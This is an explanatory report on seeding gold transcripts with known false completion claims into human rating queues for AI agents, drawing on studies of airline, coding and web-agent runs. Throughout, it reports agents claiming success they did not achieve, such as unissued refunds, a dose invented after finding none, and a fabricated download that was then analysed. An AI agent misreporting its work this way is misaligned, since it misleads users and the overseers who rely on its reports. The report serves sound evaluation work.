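# Seeded gold items with known false completion claims in the rating of AI agent transcripts

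## What is a planted transcript with a false completion claim, and why use one?

A planted transcript is a record of an AI agent's work that the organiser of a rating project mixes in with the ordinary records that human raters judge. The organiser knows the right verdict in advance, but the raters don't. If the agent in the transcript claims to have completed a task that it did not complete, a rater who checks the work should reject the claim, while a rater who relies on the agent's summary will probably approve it. The organiser can estimate how well the raters check by counting their approvals and rejections across several such transcripts.

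An agent here is a language model that takes actions as well as writing text. It searches databases, edits files, runs programs or fills in web forms until it stops and reports back. The transcript is the full record of one run: the task, the agent's messages and tool calls, the tools' outputs, and the final report, in which the agent tells the user what it did. The rater reads this record and judges whether the agent did what it claims.

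Developers use these judgments to measure and train their agents. In reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, a developer can turn ratings directly into rewards, or train a second model to predict what raters would approve and use its predictions as rewards. Either way, when a rater approves a false claim, training strengthens the behaviour that produced it.

A simplified calculation shows how the incentive to make false claims depends on how often raters catch them. Suppose an approved run earns the agent 1 point, an honest admission of failure earns *c* points, and a false claim that the rater catches loses *p* points. If raters catch a fraction *h* of false claims, an agent that has failed at its task earns on average (1 − *h*) − *hp* by claiming success, and *c* by admitting failure. Admitting failure scores higher only when *h* is greater than (1 − *c*)/(1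 + *p*). With no credit for honesty and no penalty for a caught false claim, that threshold is 1, so claiming success never scores lower than admitting failure, even with perfect raters. If the penalty is 1 point and honesty still earns nothing, raters have to catch more than half of false claims. Real training is more complicated, but an organiser who does not know *h* cannot tell whether the project's ratings favour honest admissions or false claims.

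### Two judgments and four cases

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example that this report uses throughout. An airline's customer-service agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of either.

Two yes-or-no questions distinguish a false completion claim from similar cases: did the agent complete the task, and does its final report claim that it did? The answers can combine in four ways. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer 1 or 0 and defines unfaithfulness as a higher score for the report than for the work, which happens only when the agent claims to have completed a task it did not complete.

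| Task done? | Completion claimed? | Name | In the airline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True completion claim | The agent changes the booking, issues the refund and reports both |
| No | Yes | False completion claim | The agent changes nothing and reports a new booking and a refund |
| No | No | Honest failure | The agent changes nothing and tells the customer that it could not make the change |
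| Yes | No | Done but not claimed | The agent makes the change and tells the customer that it could not |

Xu and colleagues exclude the last case from their study because they consider it a kind of excessive caution. The third case, honest failure, matters more for rating because it combines a bad result with an accurate report. If raters record only whether the agent succeeded, they will give an honest failure the same mark as a false claim they have caught, and the training signal will be the same for both. Adding a separate question about the accuracy of the report avoids this.

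The definition does not require intent to deceive. An agent that misreads an error message and reports success in good faith has still made a false completion claim. Not every departure from the instructions counts, however. If an agent cannot open the file it was supposed to use and falls back on a web search, Xu and colleagues class its report as faithful only if it tells the user about the substitution.

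The first question can be judged by more than one standard. Xu and colleagues ask whether the record of the run supports the conclusion that the agent did the task as required. Advani uses a program to compare the final state of the database with the state the task called for. An agent that correctly guesses an answer it should have looked up could pass Advani's test but fail the one used by Xu and colleagues. An organiser has to choose one standard before planting anything, because raters who apply the other will appear to make mistakes.

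### What a hurried rater reads

The airline example consists only of a closing message and an empty database, so the steps between them here are illustrative. The customer asks to move to a cheaper flight and get the difference back. The agent looks up the reservation, searches for flights, works out the difference and asks the customer to confirm. When the customer agrees, the agent announces the new booking and the refund, but it never sent the command that changes the reservation.

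A rater in a hurry reads only the customer's request and the agent's last message. The two fit together well because the message names the flight the customer chose, gives a plausible and exact amount, and sounds confident. A careful rater also checks the tool calls for one that writes to the database, and finds only look-ups. If the rating software shows the reservation as it stood after the run, the careful rater checks that too and finds the old flight.

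The careful reading takes much longer, partly because the decisive evidence is a missing step, and a rater has to go through every step to be sure that one is missing. That may be quick in a short customer-service exchange, but sessions in *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, average about 59 tool calls each (355,000 calls in 6,000 sessions).

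Confident wording sways automated judges. Advani asked five language models, all older than the current generation, to tell false claims from true ones in customer-service transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, no judge did better than 0.65 under any of the prompts, even when given the full task specification. Advani measured the effect of wording in three of the judges. They scored transcripts with assertive closing language 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, than transcripts in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had actually happened. The best single result, 0.64, came from a judge that saw the transcript without the closing message. Hurried people may plausibly rely on the same wording, but Advani did not test this.

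### How often agents make false claims

The rate of false claims varies widely with the setting and with whether it is counted over all runs or only over failures. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the outcome. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. Advani sorted the closing messages of those failures by key phrases and found 616 false claims, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. False claims therefore made up 36% of failures and about 6% of all runs.

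The rates behind those averages vary widely. In the airline tasks, 45% of failures came with a false claim, or roughly one run in ten. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of failures did, though Advani warns that a single such domain cannot show that the checking made the difference. Across model families, the share ranged from 13% to 79% of failures. On AppWorld, a second benchmark with tasks in email, shopping and music apps, Advani looked at 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded its own verdict, and the agent had recorded success in 1,425 of them. Those runs used much older models and only two agent designs.

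The best estimate for real work comes from the research organisation Transluce, which in 2026 examined 8,600 coding sessions from *SWE-chat* and its own internal use. It found severe misrepresentation of success in 1.8% of sessions, where "severe" meant that the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Following a written rubric, a language model listed what the agent in each session had claimed about the state of the work and looked for the evidence. It flagged claims that the evidence contradicted and claims of checks that the agent had never run. A second model then argued the opposite case for every session flagged as severe, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements while they refined the rubric.

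It is probably safest to read that 1.8% as a rough indication of how often flagrant cases occur in ordinary coding, not as a rate of false completion claims. Transluce counted any misleading statement in a session, even one the agent later corrected, and included claims about side matters such as test results. But the figure leaves out milder cases, and the judging models were given only the transcripts, without the full code, and had trouble with agents that misled by omission.

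AI labs publish comparisons between models more readily than rates of false completion claims in everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that counts misleading final responses in coding tasks, including false reports of completed actions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and does not expect the rates to match real use. In a separate simulation built from 54,218 past tasks of OpenAI staff, a monitoring model gave a low-severity flag to 13.62% of Astra's runs and 19.46% of Sol's. Overclaiming success is a typical reason for such a flag, but there are many others, so false completion claims account for only part of those percentages. Anthropic likewise describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

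### Why ordinary transcripts cannot measure the raters

Suppose 2% of the completion claims in a queue are false. A batch of 500 live items, which are ordinary transcripts whose true verdict nobody knows in advance, would then contain ten false claims. A rater who rejects 30 claims may have caught all ten and wrongly rejected 20 true ones, or may have missed all ten and wrongly rejected 30 true ones. The organiser sees 30 rejections in both cases. Another rater who approves all 500 without opening any of them would be right 98% of the time.

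Comparing raters with each other does not solve this problem, since two people who both skip the check will agree almost perfectly. An organiser could instead pay an expert to re-examine a random sample of live items. If 2% of claims are false, the expert would need to check about 1,000 transcripts to find 20 false claims, and any one rater would have handled only a few of those 20. If 10% are false, 200 transcripts would be enough, and auditing becomes a serious alternative to planting.

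Planted items remove both obstacles because the organiser decides how many false claims a rater will see and knows which they are. This is possible for tasks where a program can inspect the database or files after the run and establish whether the agent did the work. Most live tasks have no such program, which is why they need raters.

False claims alone are not enough, though, because a rater who rejects everything would catch every one. The organiser therefore also plants control items, transcripts whose completion claim is known to be true. Two numbers follow:

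- The hit rate is the fraction of planted false claims that the rater marks as false.
- The false-alarm rate is the fraction of true claims that the rater wrongly marks as false, which the organiser estimates from the control items.

If a rater sees 20 false claims and 20 controls, and rejects 14 of the false claims and 3 of the controls, the hit rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 15%. Someone who approves everything scores 0% on both, and someone who rejects everything scores 100% on both, so the gap between the two rates distinguishes raters who check from those who approve or reject out of habit. Either rate reflects performance on live work only to the extent that raters treat planted and live items alike.

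### Gold questions and the missing experiment

The idea comes from paid crowdsourcing. Companies that hired large numbers of online workers for small jobs, such as labelling pictures, mixed in questions they already had the answers to. They called these gold questions, and they corrected or dropped workers who got too many wrong. Workers found ways around this, for instance by telling each other which questions kept coming back. The problem is probably worse with agent transcripts, because checking a long transcript takes far more time than the few seconds needed to answer a picture question honestly, so a rater gains more by skipping the work.

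As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants transcripts with false completion claims in a working queue of human raters and varies how many there are or how realistic they look. The nearest resource is MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts labelled for various kinds of misbehaviour, which the evaluation organisation METR (2025) released for testing AI monitors. METR built it because there were few ways to measure the monitors' accuracy without transcripts of known status. Organisers of human rating have the same problem. The closest evidence on human raters comes from crowdsourcing, airport baggage screening and code review, and applying it to agent transcripts requires inference.

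## How can the people who plant a transcript be sure its claim is false?

An organiser who plants a false completion claim has to establish that the agent did not complete the task and that its final report says it did. Reading the report is usually enough to confirm that it claims completion. Most errors are about whether the agent failed, and the four ways of making an item differ mainly in how they establish the failure. The organiser can collect failures that a program has detected, give agents tasks they cannot complete, edit the record of a successful run, or use failures that experts have found.

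### Collecting failures that a program has detected

Advani collected failed customer-service runs from tau2-bench to study automated monitoring, but the same procedure would also supply transcripts to plant. It begins with a state check, a program that compares the database after a run with the state the task required.

Advani then searched the agent's closing message in each failed run for two sets of phrases. Phrases in the first set, such as "successfully", "has been", "all set" or mention of a refund of a stated sum, signal a completed action. Phrases in the second set, such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" or "shall I proceed", signal a failure, a hand-off or an unfinished step. Advani labelled a run a false claim if the message contained phrases from only the first set, an honest failure if it contained phrases from only the second, and unclear if it contained both or neither.

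People checked 200 of these labels and confirmed 92 of 100 false claims and 91 of 100 honest failures. In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the checker found the message unclear because it mixed claims with hedges. An organiser can avoid most of these cases by discarding the unclear group and having someone read the remaining closing messages.

The readers classified only how the agent closed the conversation, so their agreement does not confirm the database verdict. The procedure could still label two kinds of true report as false claims. An agent might refund a ticket that the airline's policy makes non-refundable, and truthfully report the refund. The database no longer matches the required state and the message contains a phrase from the first set, so the run is labelled a false claim. An agent might also make two of three requested changes and accurately report those two. The program gives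 no partial credit, so this run gets the same label. Advani does not report how often either happens. The organiser can find both by comparing the database before and after the run and writing down which sentence of the report is untrue.

In the AppWorld runs, the labels don't depend on wording, because the agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field. Advani counted a false claim when the agent wrote "success" but the benchmark's tests failed, and excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished. These labels are less ambiguous, but the agents write no closing message, so someone would have to add one before the runs could go into an ordinary rating queue.

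The advantage of harvesting is that an agent really made the mistake and wrote the claim, but the supply is uneven. Of the 616 false claims that Advani found in tau2-bench, only 15 came from telecom tasks, which made up about two-fifths of the runs. Harvesting also works only where someone has already written a state check.

### Giving agents tasks they cannot complete

An organiser can also decide the outcome in advance. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, each with an obstacle that prevented the agent from doing what the user had asked. They ran 11 models on the tasks and checked whether the final answer disclosed the problem.

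| Obstacle | What the agent does when it hides the problem | Average share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answers as if it had read the file | 62.5% |
| The file opens but lacks the needed information | Gives a definite answer anyway | 76.4% |
| The file won't open, and a similarly named decoy lies beside it | Answers from the decoy without mentioning the switch | 53.6% |
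| There is no download tool | Goes on as if it had downloaded the file | 72.0% |
| The file to be downloaded does not exist | Goes on as if it had found the file | 60.7% |

In one run, an agent searched a file for a dose of the drug Xarelto and logged that it had found none. It then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In the download tasks, some agents even wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as though it were the original.

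The planted verdict is reliable only if the obstacle actually prevents the agent from completing the task. Agents in this set-up act by writing code, so the researchers restricted which software libraries the code could import, to stop agents from opening the files by another route. If such a restriction has a gap, an agent may complete the task, and the planted verdict will be wrong. Someone should therefore read the tool outputs of every run kept for planting to check that the agent did not get around the restriction.

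Xu and colleagues adapted these tasks for ACUD, a dataset of 3,210 runs by three small open models. It contains 940 false claims, 839 honest failures and 1,431 true completions. Since the obstacle already determined that the agent had failed, the annotators judged only the final report, but they still needed rules for odd cases. If an agent had to count something in a file it couldn't open, an answer of −1 or "N/A" passed as honest because it signals a problem, while 0 counted as false because the user would take it for a real count. An empty answer also passed as honest. A language model given these rules matched the human labels on 564 of 584 final reports from one of the three agents, which supports the view that judging what an agent claimed is easier than judging whether it failed.

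Xu and colleagues ran every task with three versions of the agent's instructions. One kept a standard line telling the agent not to give up, another removed it, and a third told the agent to report what it could not verify. In a later test on two of the models, Gemma3-12B made false claims in 57.9% of valid runs both with and without the line, and Qwen3-8B did so in 80.9% with it and 73.6% without it. The instruction to report what could not be verified cut the rates to 37.7% for Gemma3-12B and 33.1% for Qwen3-8B. An organiser therefore gains little by telling agents not to give up, and omitting that line keeps an unusual sentence out of the transcript.

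The form of the requested answer matters more. Guo and colleagues found that three models hid the problem in 87.5% to 95% of runs when many of the tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, and in 47.5% to 72.5% without that requirement. Strict formats yield more items, but some of the reports are a single letter or number, which only implies that the agent did the work. An organiser who wants to test whether raters believe an agent's account of its work should prefer runs in which the agent gives such an account.

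These yields come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may hide fewer failures. GPT-5 already disclosed the problem every time the file it was asked to download did not exist, but it still hid 62.5% of the broken-tool failures.

### Editing a successful run

Crowdsourcing companies faced a similar supply problem, because someone had to find the right answer to every gold question by hand. In 2011 David Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower proposed programmatic gold, in which a program takes items whose correct answers are known and adds chosen kinds of errors. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that the method can supply more gold per question without raising costs.

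A transcript is harder to alter than a simple data record because its later lines depend on its earlier ones. In an invented version of the airline run where everything works, the agent sends the command that changes the flight, and the system returns the updated reservation. The agent confirms the change and the $686 refund. The customer then asks about baggage, and the agent looks up the reservation again. After one more question about other flights, the agent sends its final report. Now the organiser deletes the command that changed the flight.

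| Later line | In the successful run | What the edit requires |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the deleted command | Shows the updated reservation | Delete it |
| Agent's message straight afterwards | Confirms the change and gives a new confirmation number | Keep the claim, but remove the number, which the agent could no longer have seen |
| Customer's reply | Mentions the e-mail that has just arrived | Remove the mention |
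| Second look-up of the reservation | Shows the new flight | Show the old flight and fare |
| Agent's answer about baggage | Gives the allowance for the new fare | Make it consistent with the look-up above it |
| Payment record | Lists the $686 refund | Remove the refund |
| Later flight search | Shows one seat fewer on the new flight | Restore the earlier seat counts |
| Step numbers, times and command identifiers | Run on without a break | Close the gap |
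| Database view after the run | Shows the new flight and the refund | Show the old flight and no refund |
| Final report | True | Leave it as it is; it is now false |

The second look-up causes the most trouble because, after the edit, the agent appears to see the old flight and carry on as if nothing were wrong. Some agents might do that, but the organiser has no evidence that this one would have. It is simpler to choose a run that ends soon after the command. If later tool calls remain, the organiser can restore the database to its state before the deleted command and run those calls again, so that nobody has to invent their outputs.

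The organiser can instead keep the command and change its output from a confirmation to an error message. Every line below it in the table still needs the same attention, and the agent now ignores an error in its next message.

Rewriting the final report of an honest failure requires the fewest changes. Advani tried this on 50 honest failures while testing automated detectors. A language model turned each closing message into a confident claim of success and left the tool calls unchanged. In one case, an agent had said a refund needed manual approval and that it would transfer the customer to a person. In the rewritten message, the agent said the refund had gone through and would arrive in three to five business days. The tool record needs no changes because the agent did fail, but the organiser should still read the earlier messages. If the agent told the customer earlier that the refund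 was impossible, or handed the conversation to a human with a tool call, the new ending will make little sense.

Editing a successful run lets the organiser choose the error and yields two items, the edited run and the original. But if the edit deletes a step that didn't matter, the completion claim may still be true. This could happen if, for example, the agent also cancelled the old booking and made a new one. A state check can rule this out if the original database passes and the edited one fails.

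### Using failures that experts have found

Many real tasks have no state check and are too open-ended for a planned obstacle. For these, an expert can examine the run and decide whether the agent did the work. This is expensive, but it lets the gold items include the kind of work that raters are there to judge.

Experts need a written standard before they judge a transcript. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, asked annotators whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Under their guidelines, rounding $5.95 to $6 is acceptable, but buying a warranty nobody asked for is not. The guidelines also separate the quality of the agent's work from the result. An agent that reaches the right product but cannot get past a login page has worked well, even though the user still has no product. If an organiser leaves this distinction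 out, some experts who agree about what happened in the run will give different answers because they interpret the question differently.

Outside annotators received such guidelines and ten practice runs, then judged 106 runs of a web-browsing agent, with at least two people judging each run. They disagreed about the outcome of 22. An organiser who planted only runs on which the annotators agreed would have to discard about a fifth of them, and the rest would probably be easier to judge than average.

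Agreement between experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two experts can accept the same plausible report and both be wrong. After their first judgments, the annotators saw an automated verifier's verdict and reasoning, and they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have simply deferred to the verifier. But one annotator described specific oversights, such as accepting a recommended house cleaner because a filter on one website showed "weekly", when the recommendation came from a different source that never confirmed weekly visits. The annotator became more cautious about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion". Experts who label runs for planting should therefore have to point to the evidence for each verdict.

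### What wrong verdicts do to the scores

State checks sometimes reject good work. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review every GPT-5.5 run that the automatic check had marked as a failure, across 165 web tasks and four combinations of prompts and step limits. The reviewers found that 47 of these 468 runs (10%) had succeeded. Typically, the answer was correct but in an unexpected format, or the check had missed a change to the website. The reviewers looked only at recorded failures, so the audit didn't measure how often the check accepted bad work.

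Wrong verdicts can be more common among harvested items than among rejected runs in general, because an agent that has succeeded will usually say so. Suppose a check rejects 100 runs, ten of which actually succeeded. If 40 of the 100 end with a claim of success, including all ten successes, then a quarter of the harvested "false claims" are true. The numbers are invented, but the effect will appear wherever agents admit failure in a large share of the rejected runs.

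Checks for other kinds of task have similar faults. HAL, an agent leaderboard at Princeton University, reports that 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks have known problems in their grading or wording. Its page for the cleaned set, which keeps the other 26, mentions answer keys that contain the wrong passenger details or require the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. An agent that followed the policy in such a task would fail the check. Advani used the successor benchmark, tau2-bench, so the figure does not apply directly to that work, but it is a good reason to read the answer key before planting any run. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, found the same kind of error in test scripts for desktop tasks. Among one agent's runs that their automated verifier accepted, the scripts confirmed 79.2%, while human evaluators confirmed 94.0%.

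Human labels can also err in the opposite direction, marking a failed run as a success. Rosset and colleagues had another expert re-check 30 runs labelled as successes in AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 expert-labelled web-agent runs. The expert judged eight of them (27%) to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one showing a mobile screenshot. With only 30 runs, the true share could plausibly be between about 14% and 44%, and some of the disagreement may come from stricter guidelines in the re-check.

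If a check wrongly rejects good work, a true claim ends up among the planted false claims, and a careful rater who approves it is scored as missing a false claim. If an expert wrongly accepts bad work, a false claim ends up among the control items, and a careful rater who rejects it is scored as raising a false alarm.

Suppose 8% of the planted "false claims" are really true. A perfect rater rejects the other 92%, approves the 8% and receives a hit rate of 92%. If the project requires 95%, it will fail a rater who made no mistakes. More generally, let *e* be the share of planted false claims that are really true, and *d* the share of control items that are really false. For a rater whose real hit rate is *h* and real false-alarm rate is *f*, and who treats mislabelled items like any others:

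- measured hit rate = (1 − *e*)*h* + *ef*
- measured false-alarm rate = (1 − *d*)*f* + *dh*

The gap between the two measured rates is (1 − *e* − *d*)(*h* − *f*). If 8% of planted claims and 8% of controls are mislabeled, a perfect rater's gap falls from 100 percentage points to 84. If the share of mislabeled controls rises to 27%, the gap falls to 65. A rater who approves everything still has a gap of zero, so mislabeled items make careful and careless raters look more alike.

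The obvious remedy is a second review. Gan and colleagues had their reviewers rank evidence in an order that would also suit planted items: the state of the website or database, screenshots from before and after each action, the recorded result of the action, the final answer, and last the agent's own notes, which reviewers could never trust over what the environment showed. An organiser should also recheck any planted claim that several otherwise reliable raters approve, since the item may be wrong.

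### Making the evidence visible to the rater

Even a claim that is certainly false makes a useless item if the rater cannot find out that it is false, because approving it does not show how carefully the rater worked.

The organiser often knows more than the transcript shows. Cui and colleagues point out that proof of success may be in changed files, application settings or background processes that never appear in a screen recording, and that even human evaluators struggle with such tasks. When they stopped their verifier from inspecting the environment, its accuracy on one set of runs, measured against the test scripts, fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

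The evidence a rater needs depends on the kind of failure. In the airline example, either a complete list of tool calls or the reservation as it stood after the run is enough. For a decoy file, the rater needs both the name of the file the agent opened and the name in the user's request. A rater can detect a forged download only if the transcript includes the command the agent used to write the file. If the agent broke a company rule, the rater needs to see the rule. Rating software that shortens long outputs can hide any of this evidence. The organiser should show the state of the database or files, but not the state check's verdict, because that would give the rater the answer.

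Before planting a transcript, the organiser can test whether the evidence against its claim is visible. A colleague who does not know the verdict gets exactly what the rater will get, judges the claim and identifies the evidence. If the colleague approves the claim, the organiser reveals that it is false and asks for another look. If the colleague finds the evidence only then, the item is hard but fair. If the colleague still finds nothing, the organiser should add the missing information or discard the item. For each item that passes, the organiser should record where the evidence is, or which steps a rater must search to establish that a command is missing.

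### Building matched control items

A control item should match an item with a planted false claim in everything except whether the claim is true. Otherwise raters may respond to some other difference, and the two rates will no longer measure whether raters check the claim. Edited runs provide the closest match, because the unedited original can serve as the control. No rater should see both versions, since comparing them would reveal the edit.

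For harvested failures, the organiser can look for a successful run of the same task, preferably by the same model, to use as a control. Advani's tau2-bench collection includes 8,146 successful runs. The control should also match the failure in length and in the tone of its final report. Some controls should contain an error message from which the agent recovered, so that raters cannot treat every error as proof of failure.

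Tasks with built-in obstacles need solvable counterparts. Xu and colleagues had a language model write similar tasks with working tools and adequate files, but the match is only partial. Two of their five families of impossible tasks ask the agent to download a named file, but none of the four solvable families does. That suited their purpose of training a detector on varied tasks. In a rating queue, however, a rater could learn to reject every download task and catch all the false claims in those tasks without checking anything. A closer control would request the same file, but make it available and provide a working download tool.

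Every part of the completion claim in a control must be true. Xu and colleagues discarded solvable runs that went wrong, such as one in which the agent read its sources but never saved the requested note. They list failed access, failed analysis and missing output as reasons for discarding runs, so they may have kept a run that saved an inaccurate summary. A careful rater would rightly reject that summary but be scored as raising a false alarm. Controls therefore need the same second review as planted false claims, including a check of the content. Runs in which the agent admits it failed cannot serve as controls, because they contain no completion claim for the rater to accept.

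## How closely must planted failures resemble real ones?

A planted claim can give a misleading hit rate even if it is certainly false and the evidence is in plain view. The rate overstates raters' skill if planted claims are much easier to catch than the false claims in live work, and understates it if they are much harder. Planted failures therefore have to resemble live ones in whatever affects a rater's chance of catching them. Other differences matter only if raters can use them to recognize planted items, a risk airports also face when they project images of weapons into scans of real bags.

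Five properties probably matter most.

| Property | How it could vary in the airline example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure | The agent never sends the command, books the wrong flight, or refunds the wrong amount | It determines which part of the record the rater has to check |
| Length of the run | Ten tool calls or a hundred | It determines how much the rater has to read |
| Distance from error to report | The agent misreads the fare just before its last message, or 50 steps earlier | It determines how far back the rater may have to look |
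| Agent model | The agent now in use, or one from two years ago | Models differ in their usual mistakes and in how they write |
| Difficulty | Nine careful raters in ten catch the false claim, or only two | It sets the hit rate directly |

Difficulty depends partly on the other four, but an organiser should measure it separately, because people may catch one failure far more often than another of the same kind and length.

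### The CriticGPT experiment

The closest experiment with human reviewers comes from OpenAI. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that reviews code. To get code with known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to edit Python code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, the original line built a list of separate lists, and the edit made every entry point to the same list, so that changing one would change them all.

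Contractors wrote an explanation of each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They then had an AI critic review the altered code and were asked to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three tries. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, and it twice replaced the critic with a newer version while the contractors worked, which changed how hard a bug had to be to find. The rule still made the bugs noticeably harder for both AI critics and the researchers to find.

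Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues show the share caught by humans only as a bar in a chart, so there is no exact number to compare other raters with. They attribute the shortfall mainly to short review time, then to unfamiliarity with particular code libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs.

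The researchers also assembled a set of natural bugs from ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low, and in which the rater had pointed out a clear problem. Human reviewers were more likely to cover all the serious problems in this code, and the bugs were less severe on average. The researchers attribute this to a person having already caught each bug once.

### Found failures are too easy, and selected ones may be too hard

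A collection of failures that raters noticed leaves out the ones they missed. OpenAI's study found some missed failures by having CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but they suggest that human raters had overlooked many real faults.

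An organiser who collects false claims from the raters' own rejections will plant the kind of claim that raters already catch. Collecting them with a state check avoids this bias, because the check finds failures whether or not a person would have.

Selecting items because they fooled a reviewer creates the opposite bias. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell correct hardware designs from faulty ones. The main set has 114 pairs, each with a correct and a faulty version of one design. Mahmud set apart the 22 pairs on which at least half the models made a mistake. On the full set, the best model judged both versions correctly in 95% of pairs. On the 22 hard pairs, the highest score was 77%, and mean accuracy across models fell from 86% to 67%. The drop came entirely from the choice of items, since the models were the same. Mahmud offers the hard set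 as a target for future models and warns that it gives a biased estimate for these 12.

Under OpenAI's rule, an AI critic selected the bugs that humans would later review, so the bias depends on how often the critic and the humans miss the same bugs. People did find the inserted bugs hard to catch. But the contractors had been instructed to write subtle bugs, and the study does not separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the rule.

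McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose steadily with model size. The researchers concluded that no trivial feature distinguished the edited code. The larger classifiers may have detected the bugs themselves rather than traces of editing, because their training data included a lot of other good and bad code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, AI critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

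An organiser can run the same test on edited transcripts, but if the classifier can't pick out the edits, that shows only that they are hard to recognise. People could be unable to tell planted failures from real ones and still catch the planted ones twice as often. *SWE-Synth* (2025) tested recognition with 11 Python programmers, who sorted real and synthetic bugs with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. This suggests that the synthetic bugs look real, but it doesn't show whether they are as hard to find as real ones.

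### What very easy and very hard items do to a score

An invented example shows how much the choice of items can change a rater's score. Suppose a careful rater catches 100% of easy false claims, 80% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones, while a hurried rater catches 90%, 30% and 0%.

| Set of false claims | Easy / medium / hard | Careful rater's hit rate | Hurried rater's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
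| Live work | 30% / 50% / 20% | 72% | 42% |
| Planted: failures that raters had found | 60% / 40% / 0% | 92% | 66% |
| Planted: failures that had fooled a reviewer | 0% / 40% / 60% | 38% | 12% |
| Planted: easy items only | 100% / 0% / 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Planted: hard items only | 0% / 0% / 100% | 10% | 0% |

If the project requires a hit rate of 60%, the careful rater would pass on the live mix and the hurried one would fail. Both would pass on the set of found failures, but neither would pass on the set of failures that fooled a reviewer. All three mixed sets still separate the two raters by 26 to 30 points, so an organiser who only wants to rank raters can tolerate a mismatch too large for estimating the live hit rate. Sets with only easy or only hard items are poor even for ranking, because they shrink the gap to 10 points.

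Very easy items are useful in one way, because a rater who misses several of them is probably not reading the transcripts. Very hard items deserve more suspicion, since some may be mislabelled. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and found six in which the "faulty" design worked as specified and had failed its test because of a quirk of the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed. Choosing the items that reviewers miss most would have raised the proportion of mislabelled items.

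*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a training method that adjusts difficulty automatically. One agent writes bugs and another tries to fix them. The bug-writer is penalised if every attempt at a fix succeeds or every attempt fails. Otherwise its reward is 1 − (1 + *α*)*s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed and *α* sets the size of the penalty, so its reward is highest for bugs that the other agent rarely fixes. This suits training, but a planted set built on the same rule would be harder than live work and would understate raters' hit rate on real failures.

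If the organiser knows the live mix of difficulty, weighting can correct a mismatched set. The estimated live hit rate is the sum of *w* × *h* over the difficulty groups, where *w* is the group's share of live false claims and *h* is the rater's hit rate on planted items in that group. This works only for groups that contain planted items. In the example, the set of found failures has no hard items, so weighting it only narrows the careful rater's live hit rate down to between 70% and 90%.

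### Artificial faults in software testing

Software researchers have long asked whether artificial faults can stand in for real ones. They judge a set of tests partly by how many mutants it detects. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small mechanical change, such as a deleted line or a plus sign in place of a minus.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with 38 real faults in a program from the European Space Agency and with faults planted by hand in seven smaller programs. They drew thousands of random sets of 100 tests and counted the mutants and faults each set detected. Tests detected the mutants about as easily as the real faults. The hand-planted faults were harder to detect, although the people who planted them had tried to make them as realistic as possible. The real faults all came from one program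 and the hand-planted ones from others, so differences between the programs may explain part of the gap.

A larger study supports using mutants as a rough guide to real faults. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used 357 real faults from five Java programs and about 230,000 mutants. Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers allowed for how much of the code the tests ran. For 73% of the real faults, detecting the fault was linked to detecting common mutants. Another 10% would need new or stronger kinds of mutant, and 17% had no counterpart among mutants.

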